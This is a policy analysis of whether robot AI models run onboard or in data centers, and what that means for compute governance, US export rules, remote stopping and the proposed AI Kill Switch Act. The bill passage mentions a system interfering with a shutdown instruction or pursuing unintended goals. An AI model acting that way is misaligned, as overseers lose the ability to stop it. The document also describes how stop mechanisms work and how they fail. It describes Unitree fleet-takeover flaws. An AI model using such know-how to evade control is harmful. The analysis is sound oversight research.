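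**Warehouse.** Unreliable Wi-Fi favors onboard action, but a warehouse robot also needs to know which box to fetch next, and its orders usually arrive over the network. About 45% of robots with onboard action would have enough stored work, or a repetitive enough job, to stay useful for an hour. Perhaps 15% of the rest would have a suitable fallback, and the total comes to about 40%. A warehouse could raise this share just by sending each robot a longer list of tasks.

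**Home.** Sunday reportedly moved its model onboard because of home Wi-Fi, Google's onboard model already handles familiar tasks, and European privacy law gives makers another reason to keep video in the house. Renting a remote processor costs about as much as buying a chip for a robot used two hours a day, so price alone doesn't decide where action runs. Planning is more likely to be remote, because people make unusual requests, a remote planner is cheap, and AI companies want to sell their assistants. About 75% of robots with onboard action could probably keep folding or tidying offline. The other 25% would include robots that stop because their maker requires a subscription check or a remote safety model. If 30% of the robots with remote action also have a good fallback, about 68% of all home robots could keep working offline.

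Gaps in mobile coverage favor onboard models for outdoor robots. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running AI Inference* calls cloud-dependent processing impossible for machines that work without a connection. NVIDIA sells hardware for onboard processing, but Chiam and colleagues, who otherwise favor data centers, agree. Some robots with onboard models will still have to stop when they lose their connection, because local permits or safety rules may require remote supervision. If 75% of the robots that control their actions onboard are allowed to continue, and 20% of the rest have a fallback, about 71% of outdoor robots could work offline.

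**Military.** Jamming is the main reason for the high onboard share. It also makes distant planners unreliable, although a nearby vehicle could carry a larger planner than the robot can. The evidence is weakest for this row, because armies publish little about their robots' computers and drones are an imperfect guide to ground robots. A rule that a person must approve the use of a weapon could stop an armed robot from attacking while offline, but it could still scout or carry supplies.

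The overall figures at the start of this section give equal weight to the four civilian kinds of robot, but the real mix could be quite different. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts that about 90% of humanoids in 2050 will do mainly industrial and commercial work, while *Physical AI, part 2* (Huskey and Cook, 2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that 62% will be in households by 2060. If 10% of robots were in homes and the rest were divided between factories and warehouses, about 53% could work offline. If 62% were in homes, the share that could work offline would also be about 62%.

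The chance that most of the computing happens off the robots is lower, at 30% to 50%. If 80 robots in 100 keep one onboard chip busy and the other 20 use remote action models, each of those 20 would need more than four chips' worth of remote computing before most of the computing was remote. A small VLA on a shared server needs far less, while DreamZero needs about two to twenty chips' worth per robot, depending on how efficiently robots share processors. The result depends on whether robots adopt very large action models, because occasional calls to a remote planner add little computing.

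### What would change these estimates by 2028

The split depends partly on whether larger robot models keep getting better. The leading robot models have only about 5 to 14 billion parameters, and Chiam and colleagues call it an open question whether scaling will improve them as it did language models. Recent releases are still small. Unitree published a 6-billion-parameter model in September, according to 机器之心's *提速10.7倍！这个端侧推理引擎一开源，机器人本体跑大模型终于不卡了* (2026).

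An independent test of unfamiliar tasks on real robots could change this forecast. The test would compare a model of at least 50 billion parameters with the best model that fits on a robot. If the larger model succeeds at least 20 percentage points more often by the end of 2028, the forecast share of robots with onboard action should fall by 15 points in factories and 10 points in homes and warehouses. The chance that most computing happens off the robots should rise to about 65%. The share able to work offline should fall by only 3 to 10 points, because many makers would keep a smaller model as a fallback.

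If the gap is below 5 points, the estimates for onboard action should rise by about 8 points in factories and 5 in homes and warehouses, and the estimated chance that most computing happens elsewhere should fall to about 20%. If the gap is between 5 and 20 points, the estimates should stay roughly the same.

Carr calls slow progress in onboard memory bandwidth the main obstacle to general autonomous robots, and expects capable models to follow soon after bandwidth improves. If bandwidth grows as fast over the next decade as it did over the last one, the largest model that a robot's chip can run ten times a second would grow from about 10 billion parameters to about 107 billion by 2035. If it grows only as fast as it did between the Orin and Thor chips, by a third in about three years, the limit would be about 26 billion.

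NVIDIA's next top module is the best thing to watch because the company will have 69% of this year's market for robot AI chips, according to *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026). If the module matches the RTX Spark's 600 GB per second, uses no more than 130 watts and costs no more than $5,000, the share of robots with onboard planning should rise by 10 percentage points in every row, and the share with onboard action in factories should rise by 5. If the best robot module on sale at the end of 2028 is still below 350 GB per second, the share with onboard planning should fall by 10 points.

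More bandwidth would help world action models less, because arithmetic often limits their speed. Judging by Xu and colleagues' speed tests, a faster method of generating actions could also have the same effect as a better chip.

The useful measure of network reliability is how often an answer reaches the robot after it has run out of movements to carry out. If only one answer in a million came late, the factory robot in the earlier example would stall about once in 17 shifts. New standards such as 5G Advanced and 6G are not enough on their own to change the estimates.

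By 2028, an operator might publish at least six months of data from 100 or more robots moving around customers' buildings. If fewer than one answer in a million arrived too late, the forecast for onboard action in warehouses should fall by 12 points, with most of those points going to on-site servers. The same result in ordinary homes should lower the home forecast by 8 points, with most going to data centers. In either case, the forecast share of robots able to work offline would fall by about 4 points. If makers still describe Wi-Fi as a leading cause of failure at the end of 2028, the forecast for onboard action should rise by about 4 points in both warehouses and homes.

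The first and third changes would reinforce each other, because makers would have a better remote model and a dependable way to reach it. A legal change could affect offline work more than either. If a major market required home robots to stop within a minute of losing a heartbeat signal, almost none of the robots that complied could work offline for an hour, even if they all ran their models onboard.

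## What would each outcome do to compute governance?

If robots run their models in data centers, governments can work through the companies that own the processors to find out who controls a fleet and cut off a dangerous customer. If robots run their models onboard, governments lose most of that power once the chips are sold. But in either case, today's compute rules would not cover most robot models, because the rules target large training runs and large clusters of chips, and robot models are small.

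### Four properties of AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that regulators can control AI chips, meaning high-end data center chips, more easily than data, algorithms or trained models because the chips are detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by very few companies. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They expected phones and similar devices to do a lot of inference, but not to run the most powerful models. A robot can hurt someone without running a very powerful model, so it's worth testing how well the four properties apply to the chips in robots.

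**Detectability.** Large AI systems need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. If a million robots used DreamZero at once, with seven robots to each B300, they would need about 143,000 processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that each processor draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so the processors alone would need 170 to 200 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A million Thors at full power would draw 130 megawatts, but that demand would be spread across a million places. A regulator could easily see the robots but would have difficulty seeing what they were running.

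Remote planning would be harder to spot than remote control. If each robot requested 300 plans a day, and each plan used a whole B300 for one second, a million robots would need only about 3,500 processors and 5 megawatts. The robots' requests would also mix with ordinary chatbot traffic.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can usually stop others from using it. A cloud company can therefore stop serving a customer at any time, but a maker of onboard chips can only refuse to sell them. An on-site server is closer to the onboard case because the factory usually owns it.

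Robots' computing is easier to measure in data centers than onboard. Cloud companies charge for each hour of processor time, so they already know how much each customer uses. A regulator can estimate the total capacity of onboard chips by multiplying the number sold by their speed, but can't tell from that how many hours the chips run or what they compute.

Of the properties that compute governance relies on, the **small number of chipmakers** survives best when robots think onboard. TSMC makes both Thor and NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center processors, and NVIDIA leads both markets. But a robot doesn't need the newest chip. Samsung made the older Orin on an 8-nanometer process, and with good software Orin produced new actions ten times a second. Sastry and colleagues' supply-chain argument concerns chips made at 7 nanometers or below. Denying a country the newest chips would therefore not stop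 it from building useful robots.

### Training thresholds

Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain number of operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training data: two to run the model, and about four to work out how to adjust its weights. For a model the size of DreamZero, trained on an assumed trillion tokens, that gives:

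6 × 14 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²² operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The robot model's training took about 1/119 of that threshold. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on the same amount of data would still take only 1/33 of it. Whether the model runs onboard or in a data center makes no difference, because the rule counts only training operations.

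A threshold low enough to cover robot models would also cover many ordinary chatbots, unless it applied only to models that control machines. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes the same 8.4 × 10²² operations, and people run models of that size on laptops. A 2023 US executive order set a precedent for a separate threshold for one kind of model. Its reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

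Training thresholds are more likely to cover planners. Google's robot planner, for example, builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. If such a model is above the EU threshold, its developer already has to assess and reduce its risks, and a regulator could ask about its use in robots. The regulator would have no such basis for asking about a small action model from a robotics startup.

Training a robot model is also fairly easy to hide. At 40% of their rated speed, 100 B200 processors could finish the training in this example in nine or ten days. They would draw about 140 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what a large data center uses. Training would still happen in a data center, but it could be one too small to stand out in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues accept that the amount of training compute is a poor guide to the risk from some specialized models, and that governments will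 need other tools for those models.

### How much computing a robot fleet contains

A Thor does arithmetic about a tenth as fast as a B200, so a million robots with one Thor each would match 100,000 B200s in speed. At full rated speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eleven hours. That might suggest a robot maker could secretly train a very large model on its fleet.

The slow connections between the robots make this impractical. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips repeatedly exchange updates to the weights. For a model with 14 billion parameters, each update is about 28 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A B200 can send it to a neighboring processor in about 30 milliseconds, but a home connection with a 20 Mbps upload speed would need about three hours. Common training methods also need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 224 GB for this model, while a Thor has 128 GB,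 so the robots would have to split the model between them and exchange even more data.

Newer methods reduce this barrier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes algorithms that cut communication between processors by a factor of a thousand or more. A thousandfold cut would reduce the three hours to an average of 11 seconds per step. Developers have already trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on computers spread around the world. But the paper lists the quality of such models, and how far the method can scale, as open questions. Robots would also be poorly suited to this kind of training because they move around, lose their connections and have other work to do.

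Sastry and colleagues discuss deliberately limiting the links between AI chips, so that buyers could use them in small groups but not join them into a huge cluster. Robots already have roughly this limit because they rely on Wi-Fi and mobile networks.

The limit does not prevent inference. A million robots could each run a separate copy of a language model without exchanging any data, and a Thor can run one with 30 billion parameters at a useful speed. Anyone who controlled the fleet's software updates could use it this way while the robots were charging. A regulator who counted only data-center chips would miss this capacity. For comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The robot fleet's capacity is smaller than that of those chips but still substantial.

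### Thor and the US export rules

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules, as published in the Federal Register (2025), score each chip by its "total processing performance":

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each input

Regulators use the number format that gives the highest score, and they don't count gains from skipping zeros in the weights. Without those gains, Thor performs 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second, half of what NVIDIA advertises. Multiplying 1,035 by 4 bits gives a score of 4,140, and the 8-bit and 16-bit figures give the same score.

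Thor scores about 14% below the main threshold of 4,800. But the controls can also cover a chip that scores at least 1,600 if its performance density reaches 5.92 points per square millimeter. Chiam and colleagues put the area of a robot chip like Thor at around 400 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 10. Thor seems to avoid the controls under this second test only because the rules exempt chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers.

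NVIDIA's compliance guide for the developer kit of Thor's car version is consistent with this reading. It lists the export class 4A994.L, which has much lighter controls than the class for advanced AI chips (NVIDIA, 2025).

| US rule | Limit | How Thor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Score of 4,800 | 4,140, so below it |
| Density test | Score of 1,600 and 5.92 points per mm² | About 10 per mm², but exempt as a non-data-center chip |
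| Case-by-case licenses for China, since January 2026 | Score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Well below both, and outside the license requirement anyway |
| Remote access for Chinese companies, since November 2026 | Total score of 12,000,000 in a data center | Equal to about 2,900 Thors, but the rule doesn't count chips in robots |

The next generation of Thor could easily cross the main threshold of 4,800, since it would need only 16% more arithmetic performance. It might still qualify for one of the exceptions for chips not meant for data centers. NVIDIA could also improve the chip without raising its score, which measures only arithmetic performance. A Thor with twice the memory bandwidth would be a much better robot computer and would still score 4,140. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) includes a bandwidth limit, but it is 24 times Thor's bandwidth and applies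 only to license applications for more powerful chips.

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, treats remote and onboard models very differently. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 points of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centers count together toward that threshold.

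A B300 has about 14 times Thor's arithmetic performance, or roughly 58,000 points, so the limit equals about 207 B300s. If each B300 served seven robots, they could run DreamZero for about 1,450 robots. A Chinese company that controlled a larger fleet from a data center in Malaysia, for example, would exceed the limit. The same company could put a Thor in each of 100,000 robots without reaching any limit in the table. For Chinese robot makers, the US rules therefore favor onboard computing.

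### What a data-center provider can do

A company that rents out processors can identify its customers. Sastry and colleagues propose requiring it to verify their identities, much as banks do, and to report unusually large use to regulators. The revoked 2023 order called for checks on foreign customers. The November rule also creates some pressure to check customers, and Morrison Foerster advises data-center operators to review how they do so.

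The provider can also refuse service. If a robot injured someone and investigators traced its commands to an account, the provider could close that account within minutes. Sastry and colleagues compare this with shutting down the servers of an illegal website whose owners are anonymous. They also suggest attaching conditions to service, such as a cap on computing or an independent safety audit before a large deployment. A provider could, for example, ask for test results before serving more than 1,000 robots.

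If the provider also runs the model on its servers, it can correct every robot at once. A robot using DreamZero requests new movements at least every 1.6 seconds, so a corrected model would control the whole fleet almost immediately. Robots with onboard models each have to download and install the correction, and some may be switched off or out of range.

These powers are weaker against small customers. Somebody who wanted to misuse five robots would need less than one B300, which reporting rules for large clusters would not cover. A large customer could also stay under a limit by dividing its work among several providers. Kryś and colleagues expect such splitting to become easier as training spreads across sites, which makes customer checks more important. For robots, the checks would have to apply to every customer, however little computing power they rent.

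A company that only rents out processors may not know that its customer has robots. As Sastry and colleagues note, a chip receives only very low-level instructions, and providers can't freely inspect their customers' work without exposing trade secrets and private data. Steady internet traffic can reveal that a cluster is doing inference rather than training, but DreamZero generates video, so it might look much like an ordinary video service. The company that runs the model is better placed to know that it is controlling robots, because it receives the camera images and sends back the movements.

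The likely split also limits what providers can do by cutting off a customer. If the estimates above are right, doing so in 2035 would, in most homes, disable at most the robot's planner, and the robot could still move.

### What survives when the model is onboard

Governments would still have some ways to influence robots with onboard models. Developers train the models centrally, and a regulator can require tests before a maker installs one. Makers can send updates to robots that connect to the internet, so a regulator can order a maker to correct a fault, as it can with cars. Because few companies make suitable chips, a government could also require those companies to sell only to robot makers that meet certain conditions. These measures don't require special features in the chip, but they work poorly when the maker is in a country that won't cooperate or the owner keeps the robot offline.

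Of several proposals to build controls into the chip itself, location checking is the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether smugglers have diverted them. A House committee approved it on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating over it as part of the annual defense bill, and Rehman expected a final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods such as inspections and electronic checks.

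In an electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Given the speed of signals in fiber, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so another computer can't answer for it.

The method seems practical for data centers. Developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said NVIDIA told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET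 at Georgetown University, concludes that electronic checks are affordable and would produce useful leads about smuggling, but have serious weaknesses and need inspections to back them up.

Location checks would be less reliable for chips in robots. A busy Wi-Fi network can add 25 milliseconds to a reply, which increases the chip's possible distance by up to 2,500 kilometers. Repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply would help. Silence from a data-center chip is suspicious, but a robot routinely goes silent when its battery is flat or it leaves coverage. Inspectors also can't visit a million homes the way they can visit a few hundred data centers. The bill as introduced in 2025 applied only to the export classes for advanced AI chips, which don't include today's Thor, so Thor would not need location checks.

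Some computers already check software signatures at startup. The chip checks a digital signature on the first program before running it, that program checks the next one, and the last can refuse to load any model without an approved signature. NVIDIA's Jetson modules support signed startup software, and the robot maker decides whose signatures to accept. A law could require makers to accept only models that had passed a safety test, but neither the Chip Security Act nor the export rules above do so. Such a law would also restrict researchers. Apple's team was able to run its own models on a Unitree G1 only because it could install outside software on the robot.

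Sastry and colleagues also describe a chip with a license that a regulator would have to renew regularly. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. This was an early proposal in 2024, and they considered it justified only where the possible harm is extremely high. In a robot, the chip would also need a safe way to stop in the middle of a task. Opponents of built-in controls also worry about security, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location checks would create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

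### When anyone can download the model

Many robot models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This weakens control over both onboard and data-center computing. If a cloud company refuses a customer, the customer can run an open model on a nearby desktop graphics card. Customers can also use older chips if new robot chips won't run unsigned models. Adapting a model to a new robot takes some work, but sometimes only a few hours.

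Governments can do little to recall model weights after publication. Sastry and colleagues compare the problem with the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. The November rule also removed a January 2025 export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. That control covered only unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have applied to current robot models.

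Hardware controls still matter if the best robot models are too large for cheap chips. Someone who downloads a model that needs two GB200s must still buy or rent them, and a provider or exporter can refuse. There is no similar chance to refuse someone who runs a 5-billion-parameter model on a gaming card. The size of future robot models therefore affects compute governance more than the computer's location does. Governments will have some control if large world action models become the standard, even when the weights are public, but very little if small VLAs remain good enough.

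### Power over many robots at once

The ability to refuse or correct a million robots at once is also dangerous. A company that runs the model for a whole fleet could make every robot worse with one faulty change. A hacker who broke in could command all of them, and a government could force the company to command them on its behalf. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing can help powerful groups suppress dissent or protect their position, and that remote off-switches give attackers a valuable target. Those risks are more serious when the computers control robots in homes, hospitals and factories.

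Under the November rule, who needs a license depends partly on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, and Washington could change the list of countries affected. Because of that risk, a foreign government might not want its country's factories to rely on American servers, and might prefer onboard models or servers of its own. Strict controls on remote computing could therefore push robots toward onboard models, which are the hardest to control.

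Onboard models reduce this concentration but don't remove it. A maker that can update every robot can also install a harmful model on all of them, though owners and investigators have more time to notice if the update spreads over several days. Requiring approval from more than one organization could protect both kinds of fleet. Sastry and colleagues describe a system in which chips would start a risky training run only if several parties had signed it. The same method could require both the maker and an independent safety body to sign a new model before it reached a fleet. It would also slow urgent corrections, because the safety body would have to sign those too.

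## Can a deployed robot be stopped from a distance?

Someone far away can stop a robot if it is connected and its maker has built in a way to do so. If the robot runs its model onboard and is offline, no message can reach it, and it keeps going until a person beside it presses a stop button, a safety system in its body intervenes, its battery runs out, or a permission it has to renew expires. A distant authority can influence only the last of these, by refusing to renew the permission.

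### Five ways to stop a robot

| Method | Who holds it | What it needs | How fast it acts | On an offline robot with an onboard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone within reach | A person close to the robot | At once, after the person gets there | Works |
| Independent onboard safety controller | The maker sets its rules and nobody operates it | Working sensors and a hazard that it can recognize | Usually a fraction of a second | Works |
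| Remote stop command | Owner, operator or maker | A connection, and a computer in the robot that obeys | Usually under a second after someone sends it | Fails |
| Withdrawal of remote inference | Whoever runs the server | A robot that can't work without that server | One or two seconds if the server generates movements | No effect |
| Permission that expires | Whoever issues the renewals | A reliable clock, and software that enforces the expiry | Seconds to days, depending on how long each permission lasts | Works after the expiry |

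Some robots have two stop buttons. Agility's humanoid Digit has one on its body and a wireless one, according to Rocking Robots. The wireless button sends a command over a short range, so a warehouse worker can stop the robot without walking up to it.

A safety controller is a small separate computer that can halt the robot even if the main computer has crashed or chosen a bad movement. According to The Robot Report, Digit's controller meets "Performance Level d", an industrial reliability grade. For each safety function, the grade allows a dangerous failure rate of between one per ten million hours and one per million hours. If 10,000 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, their controllers would have between 4 and 40 such failures a year. Most would do no harm, because a failed controller matters only if the robot needs it before someone repairs it. The larger limitation is that a controller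 can react to simple hazards, such as a person standing too close, but can't recognize that a robot is loading the wrong truck.

A remote command can help when a robot is loading the wrong truck, but it is a poor defense against collisions. The network may add only a tenth of a second of delay, but a person has to notice the problem first. If a supervisor watching many robots takes five seconds to react, a robot walking at 1 meter per second travels 5 meters in that time. The remote supervisor required by the EU's Machinery Regulation will be able to restart a machine as well as stop it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* from CEMA, the European farm-machinery association.

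If the server stopped providing inference, lab robots running DreamZero or π0.7 would stop within two seconds, but a robot that has only its planner on the server may keep working.

Unlike a stop command, an expiring permission stops the robot when a message fails to arrive. Suppose a maker sends each robot a new signed permission every hour, and each permission lasts 24 hours. If the maker stops sending them, every robot stops between 23 and 24 hours later. A robot that loses its connection keeps working for just as long, so an ordinary internet outage doesn't stop it. With permissions that last one minute, the maker could stop a robot within a minute, but any Wi-Fi failure longer than that would stop it too. The heartbeat that Boston Dynamics offers for Spot is in effect a very short permission.

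The weak point is that an owner who controls the robot's software can remove the check or turn back the clock, unless the robot's chip blocks altered software from running.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

An industrial arm usually has brakes that close when the power fails, so cutting the power stops it in place. A humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced, so it collapses without power. If a 70-kilogram robot's center of mass falls 70 centimeters, the fall releases about 480 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 7 meters. The robot may also be carrying a load. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, can lift about 50 pounds, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

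Engineers therefore distinguish between a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, and a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how a category 1 stop lets Digit stop without falling over. But this kind of stop needs working motors and balance software. If the balance software has failed, the robot may fall whatever anyone does, and the only protection is to keep people away from it.

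Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company's third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication with it failed. Next they put a safety controller in the body and programmed a category 1 stop for lost communication. Agility has little reason to invent this problem with its own robot, so the account is fairly good evidence that a legged robot needs its safety controller onboard, wherever its model runs. The programmed stop also means Digit can halt when it loses contact, even if its own computers could continue the job.

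The deployed robots still had to work behind barriers. Agility's chief business officer told Bloomberg that "you cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse" if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The company's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, uses onboard sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a sensible safe state for a legged robot because it can't fall far from there. According to the same article, legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels.

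The international safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. According to the proposal for it from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the existing standard for industrial arms doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. In June 2026 the new standard was a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO. A wider vote among national standards bodies normally follows that stage before publication.

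Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. It excludes household robots, including humanoids, and any robot whose travel a remote operator controls completely. China has moved faster on general requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A low speed makes every kind of stop safer because the robot has less momentum to lose.

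### Two stops that nobody planned

Moxie was a small robot that chatted, told jokes and played games with children aged 5 to 10. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) that all of Moxie's abilities needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud. Embodied warned owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the service would probably end within days, although it was looking for ways to keep it running. The loss of funding threatened to disable every Moxie at once, even though nobody had judged the robot dangerous.

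*OpenMoxie Release*, a notice to Moxie owners, gave instructions for installing software they could run themselves, and told them to download one last update so that their robots would work with it. Owners who did this no longer depended on Embodied's servers. Withdrawing inference therefore stops a robot only as long as it can't switch to another server. A regulator might want robots to be able to connect only to their maker's servers. Families who owned a Moxie would have had good reason to object, because that rule would have left them no way to keep their robots working.

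During San Francisco's power cut on December 20, 2025, some Waymo cars stalled and blocked streets, even though they could drive themselves. They stopped because remote staff couldn't keep up with their requests for confirmation. Waymo suspended its service. It said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

Remote approval fails in this way because the robots all need it at the same moment. If 1,000 robots ask for help at once and 20 people each take 30 seconds per answer, the last robot waits 25 minutes. Renewing permissions automatically avoids this queue, but a power cut can also take down the renewal server or the mobile network. The stalled cars also show that standing still isn't always safe. A robot stopped in a fire exit or on a staircase can be a hazard, so a good stop routine should first move it out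 of the way if it can.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the main proposal for a legal power to shut down AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23. The bill does not mention robots.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions: it operates such a system or another system that incorporates it; it offers the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism"; and it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The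 Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so the coverage could change.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Unintended behavior by the system counts as a covered incident if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Some other incidents count even if no one is injured, such as interference with a shutdown instruction or the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

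The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill is therefore designed to deal with a continuing danger over hours or days, and would not help someone standing in front of a moving robot.

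The government has apparently shut down models without such a law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, asserts that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A robot that relied on either model for planning would have lost access to it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate proposal also had no timetable for a vote in September, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy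 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

### What the bill would mean for robots

The bill fits a robot that calls a covered model over a network. Suppose a warehouse humanoid gets its plans from a large general model whose developer meets the revenue test. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the robot maker's account, or to block robot control as a pattern of use without affecting other customers. The warehouse would learn of the order from the notice that the developer must send to users where practicable. The robot would lose its planner, but an onboard action layer could keep it moving.

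The bill also tells the Secretary to consider milder measures, including slowing a model down. Chatbot users would just wait longer, but a robot whose movements come from the server could stall mid-motion, which may be worse than a clean stop. Moving an operation to a backup system, another measure the bill lists, would suit robots much better if the maker had prepared one.

The bill would not cover most robot models, wherever they run. Renting the 100 processors in the earlier training example for ten days would cost about $130,000 at November's median price, less than 1/700 of the $100 million threshold. A hundred failed attempts would add only about $13 million. The bill doesn't specify whether the cost of a very expensive model counts toward a small model adapted from it, which could determine whether some planners are covered. Few specialized robot makers would meet the revenue test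 either. Agility, for example, had total revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025.

A robot with its own copy of a covered model is a harder case. A developer that only sells copies for use in robots might not be offering a "hosted service" or anything similar, and would then have no duties. If the developer also runs the model for other customers, it probably is covered, and must be able to "stop inference of a covered technology". A strict reading would include the copies in robots, so the developer would need a remote command or an expiring permission in every one of them. A narrower reading would include only the servers that the developer controls. The text doesn't make clear which reading is right, although it does tell the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make a model's weights available.

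If the robot is offline, even the strict reading helps only if the developer has prepared for it. The robot can't receive a new order, but a permission that the developer has stopped renewing would eventually expire. If the sponsors want the bill to cover onboard models, they could explicitly require expiring permissions and set a maximum length for them.

### Permits in San Mateo County

In August 2026 the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, told its staff to draft an ordinance that would require companies to pay for a permit before they put humanoid robots to work. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots for Commercial Use* reports that the county wants to track the robots and use the fees to help pay for fighting battery fires. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, said it was not meant to put guardrails on the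 technology. The article mentions no requirement that anyone be able to stop the robots.

If the county revoked a robot's permit, the robot would keep working until its owner switched it off. But the register could be useful in an emergency. If each entry listed the location of the robot's stop button and a phone number for its remote operator, firefighters entering a building would know how to stop a humanoid in their way and whom to call. This would cost very little, because the county already plans to collect data about the robots.

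### Someone else could take over the channel

Any channel that can control thousands of robots is attractive to attackers, and Unitree's robots have already had serious flaws. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a remote-access service on the Go1 robot dog that let outsiders find connected robots, watch through their cameras and, in some cases, control them. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or careless. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key, and said that it had shut the service down and that its newer robots were unaffected.

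In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a different flaw in two of Unitree's newer robot dogs and two of its humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within wireless range could take over a robot completely, and that the robot could then infect others nearby without anyone's help. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. Nine days after the disclosure, the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

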